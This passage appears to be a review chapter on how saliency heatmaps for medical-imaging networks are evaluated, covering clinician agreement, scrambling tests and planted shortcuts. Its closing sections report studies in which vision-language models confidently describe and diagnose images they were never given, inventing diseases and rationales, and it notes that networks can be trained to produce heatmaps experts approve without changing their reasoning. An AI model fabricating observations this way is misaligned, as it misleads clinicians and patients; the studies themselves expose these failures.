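*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* (Sigut, Fumero and colleagues, 2023) summarises several other comparisons from those years, which were no more encouraging. Arun and colleagues applied eight heatmap methods to X-rays showing pneumonia or a pneumothorax (air around the lung) and concluded that heatmaps need additional scrutiny in medical imaging. Van Craenendonck and colleagues tried ten methods on retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and found large differences between the heatmaps and clinicians' annotations. Singh and colleagues asked 14 clinicians to assess 13 methods on three retinal diseases and found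 that the best method for one medical problem was not necessarily the best for another.

These scores have since been surpassed, for example by the mean IoU of 0.72 in the lung cancer reader study. But IoU depends on the size of the target and the cut-off for the heatmap, so the difference between 0.16 for devices and 0.72 for lung tumours doesn't measure progress in heatmaps. Interpreting a score remains difficult, even with newer networks.

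### What a low score leaves open

When a heatmap misses the radiologists' outline, the network may have used something outside the outline, which the heatmap shows correctly. It's also possible that the network used the right region and the heatmap is wrong, or that both are at fault. The CheXlocalize researchers described these possibilities and concluded that the score can't distinguish between them. They were most worried that developers would reject a good network because of a bad heatmap.

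Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed how much of the score can depend on the network. They took a network that classified chest X-rays and trained it further on the CheXlocalize images, with a penalty for where its heatmaps fell. If $E(x)$ is the heatmap for an image $x$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $M(x)$ is the radiologists' outline, with 1 inside and 0 outside, their general recipe is to minimise

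$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert E(x) - M(x) \rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises heatmaps that differ from the outline, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. For another version of the network they swapped the inside and the outside of the outline, so that training rewarded heatmaps that avoided the region the radiologists had drawn. They illustrated the effect with Grad-CAM on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened shadow of the heart and the structures around it):

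| Finding | Version of the network | AUC | Pointing-game accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| | Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| | Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| | Trained towards the outlines | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| | Trained away from the outlines | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The heatmap method and the outlines stayed the same, and the last two networks in the table were equally accurate. A researcher who tested Grad-CAM on only one of those two would have judged it excellent or useless, depending on the network.

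The effect of the extra training on the networks is less clear. The penalty applies to the heatmap, so a network can reduce it by relying on different parts of the X-ray, or by changing what Grad-CAM displays while its answers still depend on the same features. Both possibilities are a problem for the expert's check. If the training changed what the networks rely on, a low score had described them accurately, and if it didn't, a developer can produce heatmaps that radiologists approve of without improving the network.

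Baniecki and colleagues found a smaller effect in a larger experiment that used four other heatmap methods and included vision transformers, a newer type of network. The share of the heatmap inside the outline differed by at most 0.17 between the two versions, and hardly at all for one method, layer-wise relevance propagation. But the transformers' heatmaps moved more than the convolutional network's, so switching to newer networks doesn't make the score easier to interpret.

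### Whether it helps to train networks on experts' regions

There is little evidence that training networks to focus on the regions that radiologists outline helps them generalise, meaning work well on patients unlike those in the training data. Such training ought to help if heatmaps outside the outlines were a sign that a network relied on the wrong things. Jin, Li and Hamarneh's *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* cites Viviano and colleagues (2021) as showing that heatmaps are a poor way to diagnose how well a model generalises.

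Baniecki and colleagues report AUCs for 24 combinations of network, heatmap method and starting point for training, which allow a rough comparison. In 18 of them, the version trained towards the experts' outlines was more accurate than the version trained away from them, but the average advantage over all 24 was small, at about 0.03. All the images came from the same collection, so this isn't evidence that a network trained towards the outlines would do better at another hospital.

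The glaucoma study by Sigut and colleagues does include outside data. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for signs of it on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Early damage mostly appears in the disc's lower and upper sectors on the temple side. Sigut and colleagues divided the disc into six sectors, counted the rest of the photograph as a seventh, and recorded which sector contained most of the highlighted pixels. They used 20 networks and seven heatmap methods, after dropping two methods whose heatmaps changed too little when the networks were trained on scrambled labels.

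On photographs from Sigut and colleagues' own collection that the networks classified as glaucoma, the temporal sector (the middle one on the temple side) ranked first most often, in 23% of cases, followed by the lower temporal sector with 17%. Sigut and colleagues consider this roughly in line with medical criteria. On three outside collections, the lower temporal sector dropped to fourth place, and on two of them the area outside the disc came first. They conclude that the agreement disappeared. However, the lower temporal sector's share fell only from 17% to between 11% and 14%, and seven sectors with equal chances would have 14% each.

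On one of the outside collections, G1020, the networks did little better than guessing, at best. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on ill and on healthy eyes) was at most 53%, when guessing would give 50%, so it would be strange if their heatmaps matched a textbook. But on another, REFUGE, the best network of each design still reached 85% to 89%, compared with 93% to 97% on the study's own photographs, and the area outside the disc came first there too. A doctor who rejected these networks because of their heatmaps would have rejected networks that were mostly right.

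Relying on the area outside the optic disc may not be a mistake. Sigut and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers covered the disc and concluded that the surrounding retina, for instance its nerve fibre layer, may contain enough information to detect glaucoma. They also doubt the heatmaps, because gradient-based methods can understate an important region when a network's output is near its maximum.

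They also point out that if two parts of an image contain the same information, two equally good networks can learn to use different parts. Faithful heatmaps of the two networks would then differ, and at most one could match an expert who had marked only one part. This redundancy problem applies to every comparison in this section.

### When the experts' regions are the problem

The radiologists in CheXlocalize didn't agree closely with one another. The best overlap between the two groups was an IoU of 0.72, for enlarged hearts, even though the researchers had told the second group which findings were present. On consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), Grad-CAM's IoU was 128% higher than the second group's. Since IoU can't exceed 1, the second group's score can't have been above 1/2.28, or 0.44. The gap probably reflects how differently radiologists draw consolidation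 more than the accuracy of the heatmap. The radiologists agreed much better when they had to mark a single point, with a pointing-game accuracy above 0.9 for four findings, so it makes sense to report that measure alongside IoU when a finding has vague borders.

Another way to find out what experts consider important is to record where they look. In *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* (2024), Duong, Johny and colleagues tracked the eyes of 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians as they looked at 16 photographs of faces, ten of which showed people with genetic conditions such as Down syndrome. They also trained a classifier and made heatmaps by covering patches of each photograph and measuring how the classifier's output changed.

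The average IoU was 0.15 between the classifier's heatmaps and the gaze of clinicians who had judged a face correctly, and 0.47 between successful clinicians and successful non-clinicians. But the classifier separated affected from unaffected people without a mistake on these photographs, whereas the clinicians were right 86% of the time and the non-clinicians 77%. The non-clinicians were therefore the least accurate group, yet their overlap with the clinicians' gaze was about three times the classifier's. Sixteen photographs is a very small sample, and eye-tracking records where people look rather than what made up their minds. Still, it's hard to see low overlap as a fault in a classifier that was more accurate than the clinicians it was compared with.

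### Neurosurgeons' ratings of brain tumour heatmaps

The paper by Jin and colleagues is useful because it applies several yardsticks to the same methods. In 2022, the year before their position paper against plausibility as a goal, they tested 16 heatmap methods on a network that classifies brain tumours as low or high grade. The network took four types of MRI scan of the same brain as input and was right in about 88% of cases. Doctors don't treat these types equally, and one neurosurgeon told the researchers that 90% of the reading time goes to T1C, the type taken after an injection of contrast dye.

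They therefore designed a score that takes the type of scan into account:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\, s_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the share of the heatmap's colour on scan type $m$ that lies inside the tumour, and $\varphi_m$ measures how much the network's accuracy depends on the tumour region in that scan type. If only two types mattered, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and 60% of the heatmap's colour lay inside the tumour on the first and 20% on the second, the score would be (0.6 + 0.1)/1.5, or about 0.47.

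On real patients, the best method, DeepLIFT, averaged 0.54. Grad-CAM, which had done best on the chest X-rays, came last with 0.04. For 12 of the 16 methods, scores differed significantly between right and wrong predictions, but they overlapped so much that Jin and colleagues doubted a doctor would notice the difference, so a heatmap that missed the tumour was not a reliable sign of a wrong prediction.

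Six neurosurgeons then rated the heatmaps by how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. One gave 75 out of 100 to a heatmap that marked the tumour well on a scan type called FLAIR, but would have preferred it to prioritise another type, T1C. That preference is sensible for reading a scan but irrelevant to judging the heatmap, because the network may have relied on FLAIR.

The surgeons barely agreed with one another. Jin and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

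$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement. They found 0.16, so the surgeons disagreed 84% as much as if someone had shuffled their scores at random. With a different panel of six, the favourite method could easily have been a different one.

For the last yardstick, the researchers generated artificial tumours, with round ones standing for low grade and irregular ones for high grade. The shape on T1C always matched the correct answer, while the shape on FLAIR matched it only 70% of the time. A second network trained on these images turned out to rely on T1C alone, so the correct heatmap was one that marked the tumour on T1C. Some of the average results, all on scales from 0 to 1, were these:

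| Method | Score on real scans | Neurosurgeons' rating | Score on artificial tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0.02 |

SmoothGrad, the surgeons' favourite, was nearly the worst method where the researchers knew the answer, and Guided Grad-CAM, which the surgeons disliked, was the second best. Across all 16 methods, the correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.27. The comparison is imperfect because the surgeons rated heatmaps of real scans from the first network, and a method might work better on one network than on the other. Still, these six surgeons' preference for a method would have given a developer little reason to think it was faithful.

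The way the surgeons used the heatmaps makes this worse. Jin and colleagues observed that the surgeons tended to assume that a heatmap described the network's decision faithfully, and that they accepted or rejected the network's suggestion according to how plausible the heatmap looked.

### Confirmation bias and the dermatologists

Confirmation bias can affect an expert's rating of a heatmap. For instance, a dermatologist who already finds the ragged left edge of a mole suspicious may count red there as a match and overlook the red on the healthy skin next to it.

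Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues (2023) tried to guard against this in *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*. Two dermatologists, both co-authors, first graded 100 close-up images of melanomas for asymmetry and irregular borders, without heatmaps. They then graded heatmaps from five methods for the same two signs, without knowing which method had produced which heatmap. For a third sign, uneven colour, they directly judged how well each heatmap matched the areas they found most abnormal, as if comparing it with a heatmap of their own.

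Grading the lesions first kept the heatmaps from influencing the clinical grades. The clinical grades could still influence the heatmap grades, because the dermatologists had the image of the lesion in front of them when they graded each heatmap. This bias was especially likely for colour, which they graded by comparing the heatmap with an imagined one. All 100 images showed melanomas that the model had classified correctly, so the study couldn't show whether the heatmaps looked worse when the model was wrong.

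The paper's main result is that Grad-CAM agreed with the dermatologists in 93.6% of assessments. This includes partial agreement, and total agreement was only 40%. The grades ran from 0 to 2, and a difference of one grade counted as partial agreement. If someone picked both grades at random, with equal chances for 0, 1 and 2, they would be identical in 3 of the 9 possible combinations and one grade apart in another 4, so

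$$P(\text{total or partial agreement}) = \frac{3 + 4}{9} \approx 78\%$$

A method whose heatmaps always received the middle grade would agree at least partially every time. Grad-CAM's total agreement was 52.5% for asymmetry but only 32.6% for borders, no better than the 33% from random grades.

Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues explain why agreement between heatmaps and dermatologists is hard to interpret. LIME had the highest total agreement for asymmetry, 57.5%. It divides an image into patches and colours them separately, so its heatmaps are almost never symmetrical, and melanomas usually aren't either. The researchers suspect that this explains the match, and that LIME had not picked up what the dermatologists saw. Eigen-CAM often placed a large rectangle over the whole lesion, which included the border and the abnormal colours. They add that heatmaps that behave like edge detectors are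 especially misleading for melanoma, because an irregular edge is one of the signs dermatologists look for.

When the dermatologists ranked the methods by preference, the order changed. LIME had come second in overall agreement, but one dermatologist ranked it last and the other second to last. Both ranked Score-CAM third, although it had come last in overall agreement. Their preferences were similar, so the change wasn't just noise between raters. Both praised Grad-CAM++ for highlighting the relevant areas. The dermatologist who ranked LIME last found its patches hard to interpret, even though they could outline the lesion very well.

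### What the studies of clinicians add up to

The largest collection of such evidence is *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the systematic review from May 2026. It covers 51 studies, nearly half of them from 2025, with a total of 861 clinicians. Heatmaps and similar methods dominate, with 37 studies. For each outcome, the reviewers looked at the studies that had measured it explicitly and judged whether the effect was positive:

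| Outcome | Studies that measured it explicitly | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) | 1 |
| Usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 (91%) | 0 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 |

(The remaining studies had mixed results or found no effect.)

The first three rows rest mostly on questionnaires, so they support explanations less strongly than they appear to. The reviewers classify 20 studies as descriptive, meaning that clinicians rated explanations without any formal comparison. In these studies, a positive effect on understanding can only mean that clinicians rated the explanation as clear, not that they understood the model better than they would have without it.

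Clinicians may misjudge how well they understand an explanation. One study in the review tested 27 ophthalmologists on six types of explanation and asked how well they thought they had understood them, and they often overestimated their understanding. If this is common, some of the 76% reflects a feeling of understanding rather than actual understanding, and a plausible explanation can easily produce that feeling.

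More trust isn't necessarily good either, because patients need clinicians to follow the model less when it is wrong. The last row of the table covers this and has only six studies. The two that found a benefit used unusual designs that made clinicians weigh similar cases or opposing arguments, instead of just showing them a heatmap.

Most of the studies are also small. The median is ten clinicians, and in eight studies one to three specialists simply looked at the explanations. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 8 at low risk. They rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, however well designed it was, so the rating partly reflects the number of clinicians. The risk ratings add up to 52 studies rather than 51, as do the counts of study designs, so the reviewers may have counted one study twice.

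A larger problem with the total of 861 clinicians is that it includes the biggest study's 118 participants, whom the reviewers describe as non-experts. Without them, the total is 743. This study is also the reviewers' strongest evidence that people prefer counterfactual images to heatmaps, on trust and satisfaction as well as understanding. It is a well-designed experiment, with random assignment and a sample size calculated in advance, but it can't show what doctors prefer.

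Specialists tend to rate newer types of explanation higher. Ten radiologists gave heatmaps for prostate MRI poor ratings for trust and understanding, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places, while seven radiologists in another study responded well to interactive explanations based on named concepts. Five gastroenterologists also found named concepts more clinically relevant than heatmaps. The panels are tiny, but the trend is believable. However, doctors are already familiar with named concepts, so one would expect them to prefer the newer explanations whether or not the explanations are more faithful.

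### Written reasons

None of the 33 methods the reviewers list is a written reason from a vision-language model, so we can't assume the reviewers' percentages apply to such models. In one respect, experts can judge a written reason more easily than a heatmap. If the model writes "opacity in the right lower zone", a radiologist can check whether there is one. If there isn't, she has found a definite error, even when the final diagnosis is correct. With a heatmap, she first has to guess what the red area means.

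A grader can also score the parts of a written explanation separately, for example whether the description fits the image and whether the diagnosis follows from the description. This is more informative than a single score for how convincing the text is, since a reader who already agrees with the diagnosis could miss a wrong observation in fluent writing. As with a heatmap, though, full marks wouldn't show what the model based its diagnosis on.

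## Experiments in which the correct explanation is known

Researchers can paste a small tag into the corner of every training X-ray that shows pneumonia and leave the other X-rays unmarked. A network trained on these images can get the labels right just by detecting the tag. To confirm that it does, the researchers add the tag to X-rays of healthy patients and see whether the answer changes to pneumonia. If so, they know that a faithful heatmap marks the tag, so software can score the heatmaps without a radiologist's opinion. They can also test whether people who see the heatmaps notice that the network relies on the tag.

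Jin and colleagues tested explanation methods on artificial brain tumours, for which the correct explanation was known, and the neurosurgeons' favourite method ranked nearly last. Other experiments of this type have used hospital tags, stripes, blurred backgrounds and artificial lesions.

### Scrambling a trained network

One test doesn't even need a planted feature. A heatmap that describes what a network has learned should change if someone destroys what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this as follows:

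1. Take a trained network and an image, and make a heatmap.
2. Replace the weights in the layer closest to the output with random numbers, and make the heatmap again.
3. Scramble the next layer as well, then the one after that, until every weight in the network is random.
4. At each stage, compare the new heatmap with the original, both by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which shows whether the same pixels still count as the most important.

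At the end, nothing remains of the training. A heatmap that still looks the same can't have depended on it.

The researchers used everyday photographs and small pictures of digits and clothes, not medical images. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same heatmap however many layers they scrambled. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the Guided Backpropagation one.

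With integrated gradients, the signs of the values (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer) lost all relation to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the bird in the example photograph was still recognisable in the heatmap after several more stages of randomisation, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in each picture. The medical equivalent would be to train a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its heatmaps looked the same as those from a network trained on the correct diagnoses, the heatmaps couldn't be explaining how the scans relate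 to the diagnoses.

### Why a map of edges can look medically sensible

The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector. To explain this, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a simple network in which one small filter scans the image, a ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and the network adds up the rest.

A made-up row of pixels across a dark mole shows what happens. The skin has a brightness of 8 and the mole a brightness of 3. The filter has two random weights, −2 for the pixel on its left and 3 for the pixel on its right, so the output is

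$$l = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_{i+1} - 2x_{i-1})$$

On even skin, each term is 3 × 8 − 2 × 8 = 8, and in the middle of the mole it is 3 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 3. Both are positive, so the ReLU doesn't alter them, and the gradient for each pixel is 3 − 2 = 1. At the left border of the mole, the term is 3 × 3 − 2 × 8 = −7. The ReLU replaces it by zero, which changes the gradient for the pixels nearby:

| | Skin | Skin | Skin | Skin | Mole | Mole | Mole | Mole | Skin | Skin |
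|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The heatmap is flat except at the left border. A filter with the two weights swapped would mark the right border, and an untrained network with many filters could trace the whole outline. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with more layers. This can't be the full explanation for those networks, since plain gradients passed the scrambling test.

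Giavina-Bianchi and colleagues considered this type of heatmap especially misleading for melanoma, where dermatologists look for an irregular edge. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) describes two skin-lesion models with the same AUC of 0.85, one of which had learned to use the dark corners of the images. It advises that a heatmap on an irrelevant region could be a reason to ignore a prediction, but that a heatmap on the lesion doesn't yet justify believing that the model has learned clinically meaningful signs.

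The scrambling test also has a weakness: its result depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this using pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and produced a visibly different heatmap for a random network, so it passed the test. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a faithful heatmap and a tracing of edges cover much the same pixels, so a lack of change is harder to interpret.

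In the experiment with artificial brain tumours, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM got the two best scores, although both had failed the scrambling test outright. Grad-CAM, which had passed that test, scored close to zero.

Passing the test shows only that the heatmap depends on the network's weights. A program that used the weights to generate random colours would also pass. Researchers still use the test on newer designs, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) draws too strong a conclusion from it, taking a large change in the heatmap after scrambling as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones its model uses.

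### A hospital tag on hand X-rays

A harder test is whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know it exists. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this with X-rays of hands, which doctors use to estimate the age of a child's bones. They pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty and trained a network to sort the images into age groups. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. They repeated the experiments with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

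They then checked that the networks relied on the planted signal. They added the signal to images that a network had put in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class paired with the signal. A network counted as relying on the signal if its answer switched more than 85% of the time. In normal networks, used for comparison, the figure was below 10% for every class and every signal.

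The researchers scored four heatmap methods with a measure of visual similarity. They regard values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the averages for the tag on the hand X-rays, where the correct heatmap marks the tag and nothing else:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
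| Heatmap of the network that relies on the tag, against the correct heatmap | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Heatmap of the normal network on a tagged X-ray, against the same correct heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Heatmaps of the two networks on X-rays without a tag, against each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The scores in the second row are not much lower than those in the first, even though the normal network ignores the tag. An inspector who saw colour on the tag would therefore have only weak evidence that the network used it. On the photographs of dogs, the plain gradient's heatmaps even matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71).

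The last row is about an inspector who doesn't know about the tag and examines X-rays without it. No heatmap can mark a tag that isn't in the image, so her only clue would be that the heatmaps look different from those of a normal network. They looked much the same with Guided Backpropagation but differed with the other methods, which seems more hopeful than the paper's conclusion that such heatmaps give no warning. But an inspector rarely has a normal network for comparison, and she couldn't tell from a difference alone that a tag was the cause.

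The blurred background was harder to detect. None of the heatmap methods reliably showed that a network depended on it, even though the researchers knew they had planted it.

The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects the output. It revealed the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but did poorly on the blur. When the researchers listed only clinical concepts, the results for the flawed and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. A doctor listing concepts from her medical knowledge would have no reason to include a hospital's tag.

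The third type of explanation ranked the training images by how much they had influenced an answer. When the researchers asked about a tagged X-ray, more tagged training images appeared near the top of the ranking. Here too, someone has to suspect the tag already in order to choose a suitable X-ray.

### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false signals.

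Without a warning, the median rating for a flawed network was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who saw any of the three types of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2, while the heatmap group stayed at 3. The participants were judging a dog-breed classifier, so radiologists might do better with X-rays, where they know which regions matter.

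Even a correct heatmap may not lead users to reject a faulty network. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) tested a network trained on images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. By one of two measures, the heatmaps closely matched the expected marking of the background, with scores from 0.78 to 0.98. Users still didn't reject this network as convincingly as they rejected networks with other faults. A bird in front of the sky looks normal, which may be why users weren't alarmed when the heatmap highlighted the sky. A radiologist could likewise see nothing unusual in a heatmap that highlighted the lungs, even if the network was relying on a shortcut there.

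### Planted shortcuts in chest X-rays

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, reached a more favourable conclusion about some methods. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart and added one of three artefacts to X-rays of patients with the condition: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area covering part of the lower image. The artefact appeared in 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of these patients' X-rays.

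The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion as the training images, as they would if both came from the same hospital. The AUC rose with the share of X-rays that had the artefact and was almost 1 when all of them did, so the most flawed classifier appeared to be the most accurate.

The main score for the explanations was the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the top 10% of the heatmap:

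$$\text{confounder sensitivity} = \frac{|\text{artefact} \cap \text{top 10\% of heatmap}|}{|\text{artefact}|}$$

Sun and colleagues computed this score only for images on which adding the artefact changed the classifier's answer, so they knew that the classifier had used the artefact. A heatmap with random colours would score about 0.1. But a heatmap can score highly without making the artefact stand out. If a tag covers 1% of the X-ray and lies entirely within the top 10% of the heatmap, the score is 1, the maximum, although nine tenths of that top 10% lies elsewhere. A second measure tested whether the heatmap changed when the researchers added the artefact.

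SHAP did best among the methods that work on an ordinary network. It was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. SHAP divides the image into patches, and Sun and colleagues think the small tag fitted into a patch more easily. Gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation put about the same amount of colour on the artefact whether or not the classifier relied on it, which is consistent with the false alarms on the hand X-rays.

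Attri-Net performed best overall. It is a classifier that produces a map for each disease and then calculates its answer from these maps. In the examples with bright lines, only its explanations made the lines recognisable to a person. The same researchers had developed Attri-Net, so an independent comparison would be useful.

Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding shortcuts. Their scores support a narrower claim, because the software that computed them was given the exact pixels to check. They did not test human readers, and they name experiments with readers as the next step.

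A later paper on the same classifier, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes closer to helping an inspector who has no prior suspicion. Besides a heatmap for each patient, Attri-Net provides a single picture for each disease that summarises what the model responds to across all patients. The researchers planted the tag "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays of enlarged hearts, and the text was legible in the picture for that disease. An inspector could recognise this as odd without medical knowledge or a prior suspicion. Faint traces of the text also appeared in the picture for oedema (fluid in the lungs), where the researchers had planted nothing. They attribute this to the two conditions often occurring together.

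### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Researchers can also plant features that resemble disease. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) added artificial lesions to brain scans of about 1,000 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. The lesions resemble white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age.

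To make them, the researchers smoothed an image of random noise, turned it into black and white, and trimmed the white blobs. They sorted these by compactness, which compares the area $A$ of a blob with that of a circle with the same perimeter $p$:

$$\text{compactness} = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

A circle has a compactness of 1, a square about 0.79, and a rectangle six times as long as it is wide about 0.38. Blobs with a compactness above 0.8 became regular lesions, and those below 0.4 became irregular ones. The researchers softened the edges and placed three to five lesions of one type at random positions in each slice of the brain. The network had to classify each slice by the type of lesion it contained.

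To score a heatmap, the software counts the pixels in the lesions, takes the same number of the heatmap's strongest pixels, and calculates the share of these that lie in a lesion. If the lesions cover 600 pixels and 420 of the heatmap's 600 strongest pixels fall inside them, the score is 0.7. Oliveira and colleagues compared the scores with those of two edge detectors and an untrained network.

Oliveira and colleagues were particularly interested in pre-training. Medical images are scarce, so developers often take a network that has already learned another task and retrain some or all of its layers. This is called fine-tuning. They used one network pre-trained on everyday photographs and another pre-trained to tell women's brain scans from men's, and fine-tuned both on the lesion task to five degrees. All but the least retrained versions were more than 90% accurate.

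The networks first trained on photographs classified the lesions more accurately than those first trained on brain scans. But their explanations were worse for every method when the researchers retrained only the early layers. For Deconvolution, and to some extent for Guided Backpropagation, they were considerably worse in other settings too. Because better classification generally went with better explanations, the researchers also compared networks of similar accuracy, and those first trained on brain scans had better explanations throughout. A developer who chose a network by accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that has worse explanations.

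The explanations also ranged from very good to very poor across the 2,371 test slices that all the networks classified correctly. Even if the average score were good, a doctor could not assume that the heatmap for a particular patient was accurate.

Some of the poor scores may be unfair. All the lesions in a slice have the same type, so a network can answer correctly after detecting just one. If it did so in a slice with four equal-sized lesions, a faithful heatmap would mark a quarter of the lesion pixels and could score as little as 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues report that the heatmaps generally didn't highlight every lesion, but the score can't distinguish lesions the network didn't use from lesions the heatmap missed. They also acknowledge that the surrounding tissue could act as a suppressor variable. Any highlighting there would count as an error.

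They chose not to treat experts' annotations as the truth, partly because experts may have overlooked a feature that an explanation correctly marks. Experts may also have annotated something irrelevant, perhaps because earlier studies were too small or because they mistook a confounder for a sign of disease, and a correct explanation would then appear to have missed it. Medical opinion also changes, and they cite the current dispute over whether deposits of the proteins beta-amyloid and tau cause dementia. They still consider annotated scans of real patients a valuable addition to artificial ones.

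However, the benchmark can't show whether a heatmap would mislead an expert. A radiologist asked to mark what distinguishes these slices would presumably mark the lesions, so the plausible heatmap and the correct one are the same. Jin and colleagues' artificial tumours tested this better, because the network relied on only one of the scan types in which a tumour was visible.

### From planted features to real disease

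A method that finds a planted tag may still fail on real disease. The tag looks the same in every image, usually stays in one place and has sharp edges, whereas pneumonia varies in size, position and density. Several signs of pneumonia can also appear together, and no one can say in advance which of them a network will use.

Real shortcuts are also usually more complicated than planted ones. For one patient with a benign finding, *Auditing Sybil* (2026) traced half of the cancer risk predicted by a model to the joint influence of two ECG electrodes on the chest. Other shortcuts, such as scanner settings, can affect the whole image, so there is no particular region for a heatmap to highlight. The blurred background is the planted signal most like these, and the methods performed worst on it.

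A failure on a planted feature is therefore more informative than a success. If a method highlights a conspicuous tag that the network ignores, there is little reason to trust it when it highlights a hazy patch of lung. Success is harder to extend to new cases, as SHAP's results show for the tag and the bright lines, which were tested on the same disease and the same collection of X-rays.

### Written reasons when there is no image

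Researchers can ask a vision-language model about an image without supplying it. Any description the model gives of the image is then certain to be false, however convincing it sounds. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models this way in *Mirage*, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described details of the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that evaluations often include, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Newer models have since replaced these, but Asadi and colleagues found that a newer version of a model could have a higher rate than an older one.

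The researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, ECG, tissue slide or skin photograph. In its answers, invented diseases were more common overall than normal findings and refusals, and they included heart attacks and melanomas. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a confident diagnosis of cancer.

The models also scored well on tests of image understanding when they weren't shown the images. On average they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and more on medical tests than on general ones. These percentages include lucky guesses. On a test of yes-or-no questions, for example, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would keep 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy by guessing at random.

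They also trained a small language model, which can't process images, on a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays. On held-out questions it beat the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, which guessing can't explain. Some of the reasons it wrote were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A radiologist who approved one of these would have approved a description of an X-ray that the model had never received.

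*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, reports similar behaviour in tests of six leading models on six medical benchmarks. In one example, a model answered correctly with the image missing and the answer options shuffled. In another, a model answered without the image and invented a rationale for its answer.

None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one. A better test is to swap the image for another patient's, or a blank one, and leave the question unchanged. If the answer and the reasons stay the same for X-rays that should lead to different answers, they didn't come from the image.

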